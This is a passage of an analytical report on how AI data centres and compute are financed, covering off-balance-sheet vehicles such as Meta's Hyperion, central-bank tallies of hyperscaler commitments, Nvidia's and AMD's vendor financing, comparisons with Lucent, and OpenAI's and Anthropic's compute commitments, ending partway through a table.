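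Lenders nonetheless became more comfortable with these loans. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 at about 9.6 percentage points above SOFR, the overnight benchmark rate. It arranged another $7.5 billion in 2024 and agreed a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025, at 4 points above SOFR, to buy equipment for OpenAI. The secured lenders have first claim on the contracts and chips. Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, whose price fell sharply in October 2026, can be repaid from those assets only after the secured lenders, which helps explain why they demand much higher interest.

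### Slower than a bond sale

A special-purpose vehicle takes months to set up because lenders have to study the site and the tenant, and lawyers have to write contracts that bind the owner, builder, tenant and lenders. The press first reported Meta's talks with private lenders in late June 2025. On 5 September, Bloomberg described a $26 billion debt deal, and Meta announced the joint venture on 21 October, nearly four months after the first reports. Nine days later, Meta sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds in one day. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) put Meta's total fundraising for October at about $60 billion, half of it off the balance sheet.

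| | Ordinary bonds | Hyperion's vehicle | CoreWeave's loan for OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to agree | One day for a regular issuer | Nearly four months from the first press reports | Under five months from the first OpenAI contract |
| When the project gets the money | Within about a week | About $7 billion from Blue Owl's funds at the start, then more to cover building costs | In stages, as equipment arrives |
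| What lenders rely on | The borrower's whole business | Meta's rent and guarantee | OpenAI's payments, then the chips |

The few months a deal takes to close matter less if work can start beforehand. Thousands of workers were already building Hyperion when Meta announced the venture, because Meta had paid for the early stages itself. A landlord without that much cash has to wait for its lenders, which also delays the AI developer that needs the compute.

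### What the trillions count

Companies' future commitments can be much larger than their debt. Meta had $58.75 billion of bonds outstanding on 31 March 2026, but its quarterly note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. They start at various dates up to 2036, and some last for thirty years. Three central banks have added up such commitments across the industry:

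| Central bank | Total | Companies | Recorded debt included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Over $3 trillion | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | No |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Over $4 trillion | The same seven and Anthropic | No |
| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | Yes |

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) divides the Federal Reserve's total into more than $1 trillion of signed leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies in the Bank of England's count. The ECB's figure may be higher than the Federal Reserve's largely because it includes Anthropic's commitments, though the two banks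 also use different methods.

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Of this, $1.14 trillion was for leases that had not begun and $1.93 trillion was for purchases and supplies, including $707 billion of Alphabet's contracts for equipment, energy and content. Guarantees for other companies came to only $115 billion at their upper limits, or about 4% of the total. Alphabet accounted for $51.4 billion of these, Broadcom for $29 billion and Meta for $28 billion. Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion in August, after the date of the count. The companies therefore expect to pay most of the $3 trillion in the ordinary course of business, rather than only if another company defaults.

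The totals count future payments at face value, without discounting them. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for fifteen years, with the first payment three years from now, counts as $15 billion, but at a 6% discount rate it is worth about $8.6 billion today. The totals also count guarantees at their maximum cost, although Meta would owe nothing on its Hyperion guarantee if it kept renewing its lease for sixteen years. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that the $4 trillion is a total of obligations that could create exposure, not of losses.

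These sums also do not measure money raised. Unlike a bond sale by Oracle, a promise by Alphabet to buy electricity in 2030 brings in no cash. Some of the promises help other companies borrow, but if a developer borrows $8 billion against a $12 billion lease with Microsoft, the project has $8 billion of debt finance, not $20 billion. Adding Anthropic's commitments to Alphabet's can also count the same machines twice. The Bank of England's total already includes recorded debt, so adding the hyperscalers' bonds to it would count them twice.

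### Spreading risk or hiding debt

Meta describes its venture as a way to build quickly and stay flexible. The case for such deals in general is reasonable. Insurers want steady income to cover pensions they must pay decades from now, while a technology company would rather save its own borrowing capacity for chips. A vehicle divides the cost among investors who know what they are buying, and if a project fails, its lenders usually have no claim on the owner's other businesses.

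Central banks are more suspicious of these obligations, which the BIS study calls "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly sit outside company balance sheets. The ECB makes the same point about hyperscalers' contracts, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". An investor who looks only at a company's recorded debt could easily think it has much more room to borrow than it does.

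The central banks have the better argument about Hyperion. Meta's guarantee leaves it with much of the risk that the campus loses value, and the bonds' A+ rating, one grade below Meta's own, suggests that investors are relying largely on Meta. The vehicle was also slower than an ordinary bond sale. Meta pays higher interest in exchange for two main benefits, lower recorded debt and the option to leave. "Hiding" is too strong a word, though, because Meta has published the guarantee's main terms and anyone can add the vehicle's debt to Meta's own. The case for speed is much stronger for companies like TeraWulf and CoreWeave, which used other companies' promises to finance projects they could not otherwise have afforded.

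Such debt may not always stay with the vehicle. In December 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from investment vehicles it had set up outside its accounts, to avoid rating downgrades and forced sales. Those vehicles depended on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew within weeks. Hyperion's bonds run for more than twenty years, so its lenders cannot withdraw in the same way. But a tenant may still feel pressure to rescue a vehicle if it wants to keep borrowing for later projects.

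If a tenant stops paying and no guarantee covers the shortfall, the losses could spread widely. The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt. Banks are exposed too, because they give the vehicles credit lines and lend to private-credit funds. BIS warns that trouble could spread when a vehicle has to replace an expiring loan, when private lenders pull back at the same time or when guarantees fall due. In any of these cases, a hyperscaler could have to pay more just as its own borrowing became more expensive, leaving less for new compute.

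## Chip makers and cloud companies that finance their own customers

The companies that supply AI developers with computing also help them pay for it. In vendor financing, a supplier gives a customer money or a guarantee so the customer can buy its products, as car makers do when they lend to car buyers. It becomes circular financing when the firms invest in, supply and buy from one another, so that money invested returns as sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, does more of this than any other company.

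### Six forms of support

| Form | Who pays cash, and when | If demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the customer | The supplier pays at once or in stages, and gets some of it back as orders | The shares lose value |
| Leased chips | An owner buys the chips, and the customer pays rent for years | The owner has chips without a tenant |
| Guarantee of a lender's collateral or a landlord's rent | Lenders pay at the start, and the supplier pays only after a default | The supplier covers the shortfall |
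| Promise to buy unused capacity | A cloud company buys the chips, and the supplier later pays for any time nobody else wants | The supplier rents machines it may not need |
| Cloud credits | The cloud company pays to run the machines as the customer uses them | The customer can't spend the credits elsewhere |
| Share warrants for the buyer | The buyer pays for the chips, and receives cheap shares later | The buyer gets fewer shares, and the supplier loses sales |

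Leasing often involves a special-purpose vehicle. In October 2025, the press reported that one such vehicle was raising $20 billion to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. Nvidia was to supply up to $2 billion of the equity. The vehicle would pay Nvidia in full for the chips, so Nvidia would depend on xAI's rent only to recover its equity investment.

Chip makers also give residual value guarantees like Meta's at Hyperion, but on chips instead of buildings. The Federal Reserve's November report found that they do this often, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. In the earlier example of an $8 billion loan secured on chips that lose 35% of their value a year, a full guarantee would shift the lenders' loss of about $1 billion after two years to the chip maker. The chip maker adds to its own risk whenever it releases a faster chip,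 because the guaranteed chips then lose value.

In September 2025, Nvidia promised to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, up to a total of $6.3 billion, until April 2032. In 2026 it made this a standard offer, in which a cloud company buys Nvidia's machines and Nvidia commits to renting them, typically for six years. The cloud company can withdraw any of the machines to serve a customer who pays more. This reduces Nvidia's commitment, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue. These promises totalled $36 billion on 26 July 2026, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026).

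Press reports in 2023 said that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was in cloud credits, which are vouchers for computing time. The credits went directly into computing, but OpenAI could not use them to pay staff or to rent computing from Microsoft's rivals.

A supplier can also finance customers by letting them pay later. Nvidia gives some customers with investment-grade ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculates that Nvidia's average wait for payment has risen from 45 to 60 days. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion in July, up from $38 billion in January.

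### How a $10 billion investment can cost $3 billion

Suppose a chip maker with a gross margin of 70% buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The $10 billion returns as sales, and the chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has therefore spent $3 billion in cash, before tax, and owns shares for which another investor would have paid $10 billion. More generally,

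net cash outlay = investment × (1 − share spent on the supplier's chips × gross margin)

If the developer spends only half the money on these chips, the outlay rises to $6.5 billion. At the 16.5% rate Nvidia paid in the first half of its financial year, tax on the $7 billion gross profit would raise the original $3 billion outlay to about $4.2 billion.

The chip maker can act quickly because it risks less money than an outside investor. If $10 billion of the developer's shares lost half their value, an outside investor would be down $5 billion, while the chip maker would still hold $5 billion of shares that cost it $3 billion. The chip maker also knows the developer's plans from the developer's orders, and it doesn't need a lender's consent.

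Tripling a $20 billion training budget takes about $110 billion of assets, of which roughly $73 billion is computing equipment. If one supplier made all of that equipment at a 70% margin, it could finance the whole equipment purchase for $22 billion, the cost of making it, though somebody else would have to finance the buildings. By comparison, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the three months to 25 October 2026.

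The cost is this low only if the supplier has spare chips. When chips are scarce, the supplier could sell the same ones to another customer for $10 billion in cash, so financing the developer costs it the full $10 billion. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August. When supply is constrained, Nvidia's investments mainly affect who gets the chips and add little to the number sold.

Vendor financing also makes sales a weaker sign of demand. If a supplier gives a customer $10 billion and its sales rise from $50 billion to $60 billion as a result, it reports 20% growth even though outsiders are spending no more than before. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, equal to 24% of its $177.8 billion of sales. Even if every dollar had come back as orders, which is very unlikely, its other sales would have grown by about 51% in a year, compared with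 the 96% it reported for all sales. This calculation leaves out sales that Nvidia's guarantees and promises made possible, but it suggests most of the growth was real.

### Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026.

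Nvidia's gross profit on equipment sales would have more than covered its planned investment of $10 billion in OpenAI per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, computing equipment would account for about $25 billion. If Nvidia supplied all of it at a gross margin of 75%, it would make about $19 billion in gross profit. But its investment would cover only about a quarter of the cost of each site, and OpenAI and its partners would have had to find the other $280 billion for ten gigawatts.

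The letter between Nvidia and OpenAI was not binding. In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the companies had not yet signed a final agreement, and in late January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled. Nvidia instead promised $30 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, reportedly without tying the money to gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that the company would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

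A guarantee now serves part of the letter's purpose. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The landlord is SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, which is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Nvidia (2026) announced at the same time that it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI and supplies the chips.

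The guarantee covers leases for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, in nine phases. The guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins, then shrinks over 20 years as OpenAI pays. It covers only some of the rent and power payments, and ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease or require SB Energy to look for another tenant. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI went bankrupt.

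In return, the campus will use almost only Nvidia's AI systems. By the same estimates, equipping the campus once would bring Nvidia about $108 billion in sales and $81 billion in gross profit, and the chips will need replacing several times during the leases. Nvidia would have to lose more than three-quarters of the maximum it has guaranteed to wipe out the gross profit from the first set of chips.

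Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow against a company with far better credit than OpenAI, but it doesn't help OpenAI train a larger model soon. Nvidia expects the project's first phase to open in its 2029 financial year, which starts at the end of January 2028. The letter of intent would have given OpenAI up to $100 billion in cash. OpenAI instead got $30 billion and the guarantee, which pays out only if OpenAI fails to pay.

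### AMD's warrants

In October 2025, two weeks after the letter of intent, OpenAI made a different deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this kind of chip. OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. The warrants cover up to 160 million shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages, only as it installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

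If OpenAI earned every share and AMD traded at $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion. Equipment for six gigawatts would cost about $152 billion at the same $25 billion per gigawatt, so the shares would cover almost two-thirds of it. But OpenAI has to find the money for the chips before it earns the shares. It can then sell the shares or borrow against them, so the warrants help more with the later gigawatts than with the first.

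AMD pays out no cash. Its other shareholders bear the cost through dilution, although they gained on the day of the announcement, when AMD's shares rose by about 24%, adding roughly $63 billion to its market value.

Accounting rules treat the warrants AMD gave OpenAI as a discount, so AMD has to subtract their value from its revenue as OpenAI earns them. Nvidia records its OpenAI shares as an investment and counts its chip sales to OpenAI in full, even if OpenAI pays for the chips with Nvidia's money. As a result, suppliers that give a customer similar help can report quite different sales.

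### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic has deals with several competing suppliers, all of which provide money or credit and expect orders in return.

| Supplier | Support for Anthropic | What Anthropic buys |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Convertible notes from 2023; in April 2026, $5 billion and up to $20 billion more later | Over $100 billion of cloud services in ten years, much of it on Amazon's own chips |
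| Google | $10 billion of shares at the November 2026 listing; $30 billion of funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue | Google's TPU chips and cloud services |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | About $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, running on Nvidia's chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of notes accepted instead of rent; a partial guarantee on $30 billion of debt | TPU chips, which Broadcom helps Google design |

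Anthropic promised about $2 of purchases for each dollar that Microsoft and Nvidia offered, and about $4 for each dollar that Amazon offered in its April deal. Amazon's first $5 billion was cash that Anthropic could use immediately, while Anthropic's purchases under that deal are spread over a decade.

Cloud companies recover their money more slowly than chip makers. Nvidia collects the price of a chip within months. At the illustrative ratio used earlier, Amazon would need to own about $27 billion of machines and buildings to rent out $10 billion of computing a year. If it also invested $10 billion in Anthropic, it would spend $37 billion before receiving the first year's rent. Amazon reduces that cost by designing its own chips, since it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Even so, a cloud company's ability to finance its customers depends on its cash flow and borrowing, which are already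 under strain.

Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it bargaining power. Google, Amazon and Nvidia all want leading models to run on their chips, partly because other customers follow. Fortune (2025) reports that Huang defended Nvidia's investments by pointing out that its chips run OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models. Suppliers may keep funding a developer even when its shares look expensive, to avoid losing it to a rival.

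### Nvidia's disclosed support

| Type of support | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies | $99 billion on 26 July 2026 | Already bought; the value includes gains |
| Further share purchases | $25 billion on 26 July | $18 billion due by the end of January 2027 |
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion on 25 October | Nvidia pays only after a default |
| Promises to buy unused cloud capacity | $36 billion on 26 July | First payments possible from February 2027 |
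| Data-centre leases meant for other companies | $20 billion on 26 July | Nvidia plans to transfer them before paying much rent |

The guarantee figures come from International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026), and the other amounts come from Nvidia's August filing. Excluding the Ohio campus, Nvidia's guarantees rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything on its guarantees.

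Some totals make Nvidia's support for its customers look larger by including other commitments. Tunguz adds up supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shares to get $581 billion, of which $279 billion is Nvidia's orders for memory, manufacturing and other supplies. Nvidia will still owe that money if demand falls, but it isn't financing for customers.

Nvidia has also signed preliminary agreements with several large finance companies, which aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The finance companies would supply the money and judge the projects, and Nvidia could guarantee part of the equipment's residual value. Nvidia warns that these agreements may never become final. That warning, together with the earlier letter of intent with OpenAI, is a good reason to leave the $500 billion out of any estimate of available capital.

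### Lucent and Nortel

Critics compare these deals to the loans that two telephone-equipment makers, Lucent in the United States and Nortel in Canada, made to their customers during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Many of these customers were new companies that had raised money to build networks but had few subscribers. Lucent and Nortel competed for orders by lending them the price of the equipment, and sometimes more.

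By 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees, when its yearly sales were $33.8 billion. Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion. Dozens of their customers went bankrupt after investors stopped funding them. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of these customers, the wireless network company Winstar, which owed Lucent more than $700 million when it failed in April 2001. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pressured Winstar into buying equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could report higher sales.

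Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad customer debts in 2001 and 2002, and its yearly sales fell to $12.3 billion. Nortel's yearly sales fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to under $11 billion in 2002. Both companies lost more from sales that disappeared when customers could no longer borrow than from the bad loans.

Defenders of today's deals reply that Nvidia has far more cash than Lucent had. The table below compares Lucent's $8.1 billion with the $174 billion total of Nvidia's guarantees, capacity promises and leases for others. Nvidia's sales figure covers the financial year ending in January 2027 and includes the company's own forecast of $130 billion for the last quarter. Its cash flow figure is the first half's $74.4 billion, doubled to approximate the full year.

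| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support promised to customers | $8.1 billion | $174 billion |
| As a share of yearly sales | 24% | 41% |
| Cash from operations in a year | about $0.3 billion | about $149 billion |
| Years of that cash needed to cover the support | 27 | 1.2 |

Nvidia could probably survive a fall like Lucent's. Its support for its customers is larger than Lucent's in proportion to sales, but much smaller in proportion to cash. Its guarantees run for up to 20 years, so it could not owe the full $174 billion at once. If its sales fell by two-thirds and its gross margin dropped to 50%, it would still make about $70 billion of gross profit a year, roughly twice its current operating expenses.

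AI developers also have much more revenue than Winstar did. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $7 billion by October 2025, up from $1 billion at the start of that year, according to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and it passed $47 billion in May 2026. But Anthropic has promised to pay far more than it currently earns, so it depends on that growth continuing.

The two sides draw on the same sales figures. Estrada (2026) calls Nvidia's August results the toughest rebuttal yet to those who see a bubble. About half of Nvidia's data-centre business now comes from customers other than hyperscalers. Tunguz notes that Nvidia was extending credit and support to many of these customers while their purchases grew by 25% in a quarter, against 13% for hyperscalers. According to EconoTimes, Kress expects the leading AI developers to provide about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026. That limits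 how much of Nvidia's business could depend on circular deals with them, unless the estimate leaves out chips they rent through cloud companies.

Investors have started to charge for the risk. The Next Web reports that the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years roughly doubled after news of the OpenAI guarantees emerged in July, from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, though that is still cheap. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that opaque financing can worsen a sell-off because investors don't know who will bear the losses.

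The comparison with Lucent is more worrying for AI developers than for their suppliers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) finds that the large chip and infrastructure companies have real earnings behind their share prices, while private developers' valuations may partly reflect circular financing. If demand weakened, Nvidia's stakes in developers would lose value, lenders would call on its guarantees and its sales would shrink, at about the same time. Nvidia could absorb those losses by refusing new deals, but developers would then lose a source of money just as other investors were pulling back.

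## Announced commitments compared with money paid out

Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI led to a promise of $30 billion. Investors have paid some other announced sums in full, but some of the largest are not due until the 2040s. Announced totals are therefore a poor guide to how much computing a developer can soon afford. It is more useful to track what stage each commitment has reached between the announcement and a working computer.

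### From a headline to a working computer

| Stage | What proves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A press release or speech | SpaceX's plan to spend over $74 billion on two AI campuses |
| Letter of intent | The letter, or a filing that describes it as non-binding | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
| Binding contract | The contract, or the note on commitments in the buyer's accounts | Anthropic's promise to buy $110 billion of services from Amazon |
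| Funding available | A loan notice or signed credit agreement | Amazon's $20 billion of bank credit lines |
| Funding drawn | Debt in the borrower's accounts, or an investor's report of a payment | SoftBank's last payment for OpenAI's 2025 round |
| Equipment paid for | The cash-flow statement of the company that owns the equipment | Oracle's capital expenditure of $28.5 billion in the quarter to August 2026 |
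| Capacity running | Satellite images, electricity records or a statement from the operator | The first buildings at Abilene, Texas |
| Capacity used for training | The developer's research and development costs | Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026 |

The order can vary. Meta, for example, was already building Hyperion when it was still looking for lenders.

SpaceX's plan is at the first stage. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company wants to build a six-gigawatt site in Cochise County, Arizona, and a gas-powered one at Starbase, Texas. The company still needs a county permit and a power contract, and both sites face public votes on 9 December. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the Arizona site alone would cost $228 billion, more than three times the full $74 billion pledge.

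The later stages are harder to follow because the documents belong to different companies. OpenAI may sign the contract for a site while a landlord takes out the construction loan and Oracle buys the chips. US accounting rules also leave gaps. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that a listed company has to disclose a customer that provides at least 10% of one year's revenue. A twenty-year contract that has not started provides no revenue, so it does not count toward that threshold.

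Satellite images can show whether a company has put up the buildings and cooling equipment, but not whose models the chips are training. Epoch AI tracks 96 of the largest AI sites. On 18 November 2026, 76 of them were operating and 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

Only the developer's own accounts can show how much computing went into training. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. These add up to $12.1 billion, but the quarterly compute bills given earlier total $8.6 billion, so the research figure may include other costs. Serving customers took between 20% and 28% of the bill, depending on which total is right, so Anthropic's training share may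 be well above the 40% to 56% assumed so far.

### Stargate, site by site

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. By the end of October 2025, they had plans for more than eight gigawatts of capacity and said the investment would exceed $450 billion.

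| Site | Contracted | Financed | Built or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts, which Oracle runs for OpenAI | About $15 billion, mostly for buildings (May 2025) | Two of eight buildings running (September 2025); later state unknown |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage builds it for Oracle | Part of $38 billion of bank loans (reported October 2025) | Unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage builds it for Oracle | The rest of the $38 billion | Unknown |
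| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them | $18 billion bank loan (reported November 2025) | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Over one gigawatt for Oracle and OpenAI | Unsettled in December 2025 | Unknown |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy builds it for OpenAI | Unknown | Probably most of the 800 megawatts SB Energy had under construction (August 2026) |
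| Lordstown, Ohio | A SoftBank site; contract terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pike County, Ohio | 17 leases for about eight gigawatts | Nvidia guarantee of up to $105 billion; loans unknown | Not started (August 2026) |

Pike County may not belong in this table, because OpenAI signed its leases there 19 months after the original announcement. OpenAI uses the Stargate name loosely, even for sites abroad such as Stargate UAE, so it is hard to say what counts towards the $500 billion.

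The financing in the table totals about $71 billion, or 14% of the headline sum. Most of it is for buildings, and the borrowers had not yet drawn all of it when the press reported the deals. Oracle buys chips with its own cash and borrowing, and it doesn't separate Stargate from its other work in its accounts. The total paid is therefore unknown.

The capacity known to be running is worth much less. Abilene was the first site to pass all eight stages, because OpenAI was already using it for some training in September 2025. Its first two buildings use about 200 megawatts, which would cost about $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's figure, or 1.5% of $500 billion. If the whole campus is now running, it is worth about $46 billion, or 9%. Spread evenly over four years, spending would have reached about $234 billion by early December 2026. The partners have almost certainly paid for more than is running,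 since they have to pay for land, buildings and chips first, but there is no public evidence that they have kept to that pace.

Some of the capacity will also come late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the Doña Ana site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022) in the last quarter of 2028, just inside the four years. In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported that the project faced serious risks and had yet to prove that it could turn its plans into data centres. Oracle and OpenAI had already dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site, according to press reports in March.

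The figures for the Pike County campus get smaller at each stage from announcement to construction. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gave the size of the campus as ten gigawatts. A Chinese report on SB Energy's draft prospectus, *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证* (李), puts the power supply at ten gigawatts and the computing capacity OpenAI has leased at about eight. Nvidia's guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts, which will open in stages between 2028 and 2030 (정, 2026, *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진*). In August SB Energy had not started building there and had no data centre running anywhere.

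SB Energy has also had trouble raising equity. It filed for a stock-market listing on 1 September, as BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported, and hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. It postponed the sale later that month because investors would not accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted, according to a press report that Cape Fear Advisors cite. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the listing might slip into 2027. Nvidia has promised to buy $3 billion of SB Energy's shares, but only in deals tied to the listing, so that investment is delayed too. OpenAI's leases are binding, but they do not provide the cash SB Energy needs to build.

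Politics could cause further delays. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed changing its capacity expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the November elections.

### OpenAI's total, from $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

In November 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. This total included both contracts and plans. The four largest contracts with published values were with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion), Amazon ($38 billion) and CoreWeave (up to $22.4 billion), and together they made up about $610 billion, or 44% of the total. Much of the rest came from agreements measured in gigawatts, including Nvidia's letter of intent.

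OpenAI has since given investors several lower figures for a shorter period:

| Date | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| June 2026 | $665 billion | To 2030 | $133 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |
| September 2026 | About $750 billion | To 2030 | $150 billion |

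The February and July figures come from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), the June figure from *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026), and the September figure from *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). The averages assume every total "to 2030" covers five years.

The apparent cut from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion came partly from a change in the period covered. The yearly average fell by about 31%, and the July figure reversed almost all of that drop. Stan notes that the July total covers "computing power and infrastructure" while the February total covered only compute, so some of the increase may come from the wider definition.

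OpenAI has paid only a small part of any of these totals. Its total spending in 2025 was $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Brockman expected it to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is 3.6% of the $1.4 trillion total and 5.8% of the $856 billion total.

That leaves $806 billion for the four years from 2027 to 2030, or about $200 billion a year. OpenAI's plan therefore already includes a fourfold jump in compute spending. OpenAI expects to pay for this partly by increasing revenue from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. It still expects free cash flow to total −$278 billion over the five years, a shortfall that investors and lenders would have to cover. Partners would also finance much of the construction.

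### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's commitments have grown quickly. Parekh reports that in late 2025 the company told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. The $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November 2026 rose to $900.9 billion in an amendment eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

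| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Half of the total thus falls after 2030. The first year's $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter. If training takes 40% to 56% of that $70.7 billion, the training budget would be $28 billion to $40 billion. Anthropic can afford this, since it had about $264 billion available after its listing.

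Most of the committed money is hard to avoid paying. The terms below come mainly from a draft prospectus described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (KSL).

| Supplier | Sum | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No; it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No; similar terms |
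| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Unknown | Only after a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly yes, with 90 days' notice |

The Google figure is newer than the rest. It was $111.1 billion in the September draft and $114.5 billion in the October prospectus, and Rijo reports that it reached $121.3 billion a week later.

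Of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing, $213.8 billion is in agreements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The other $682 billion or so, about 76%, is firmly binding. The binding share is higher for the first year, because only $4.3 billion of that year's payments have such terms.

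The conditions include suppliers securing finance, sites and permits. If a supplier cannot borrow, Anthropic may owe it nothing but also gets no machines. A developer can therefore end up worse off even though it pays out less than it promised.

### Announced, binding and paid

This table puts promises to buy computing alongside promises to invest in developers.

| Pledge | Announced | Binding | Paid | Share paid |
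|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Stargate project | $500 billion (January 2025) | About $300 billion, Oracle's contract with OpenAI (2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
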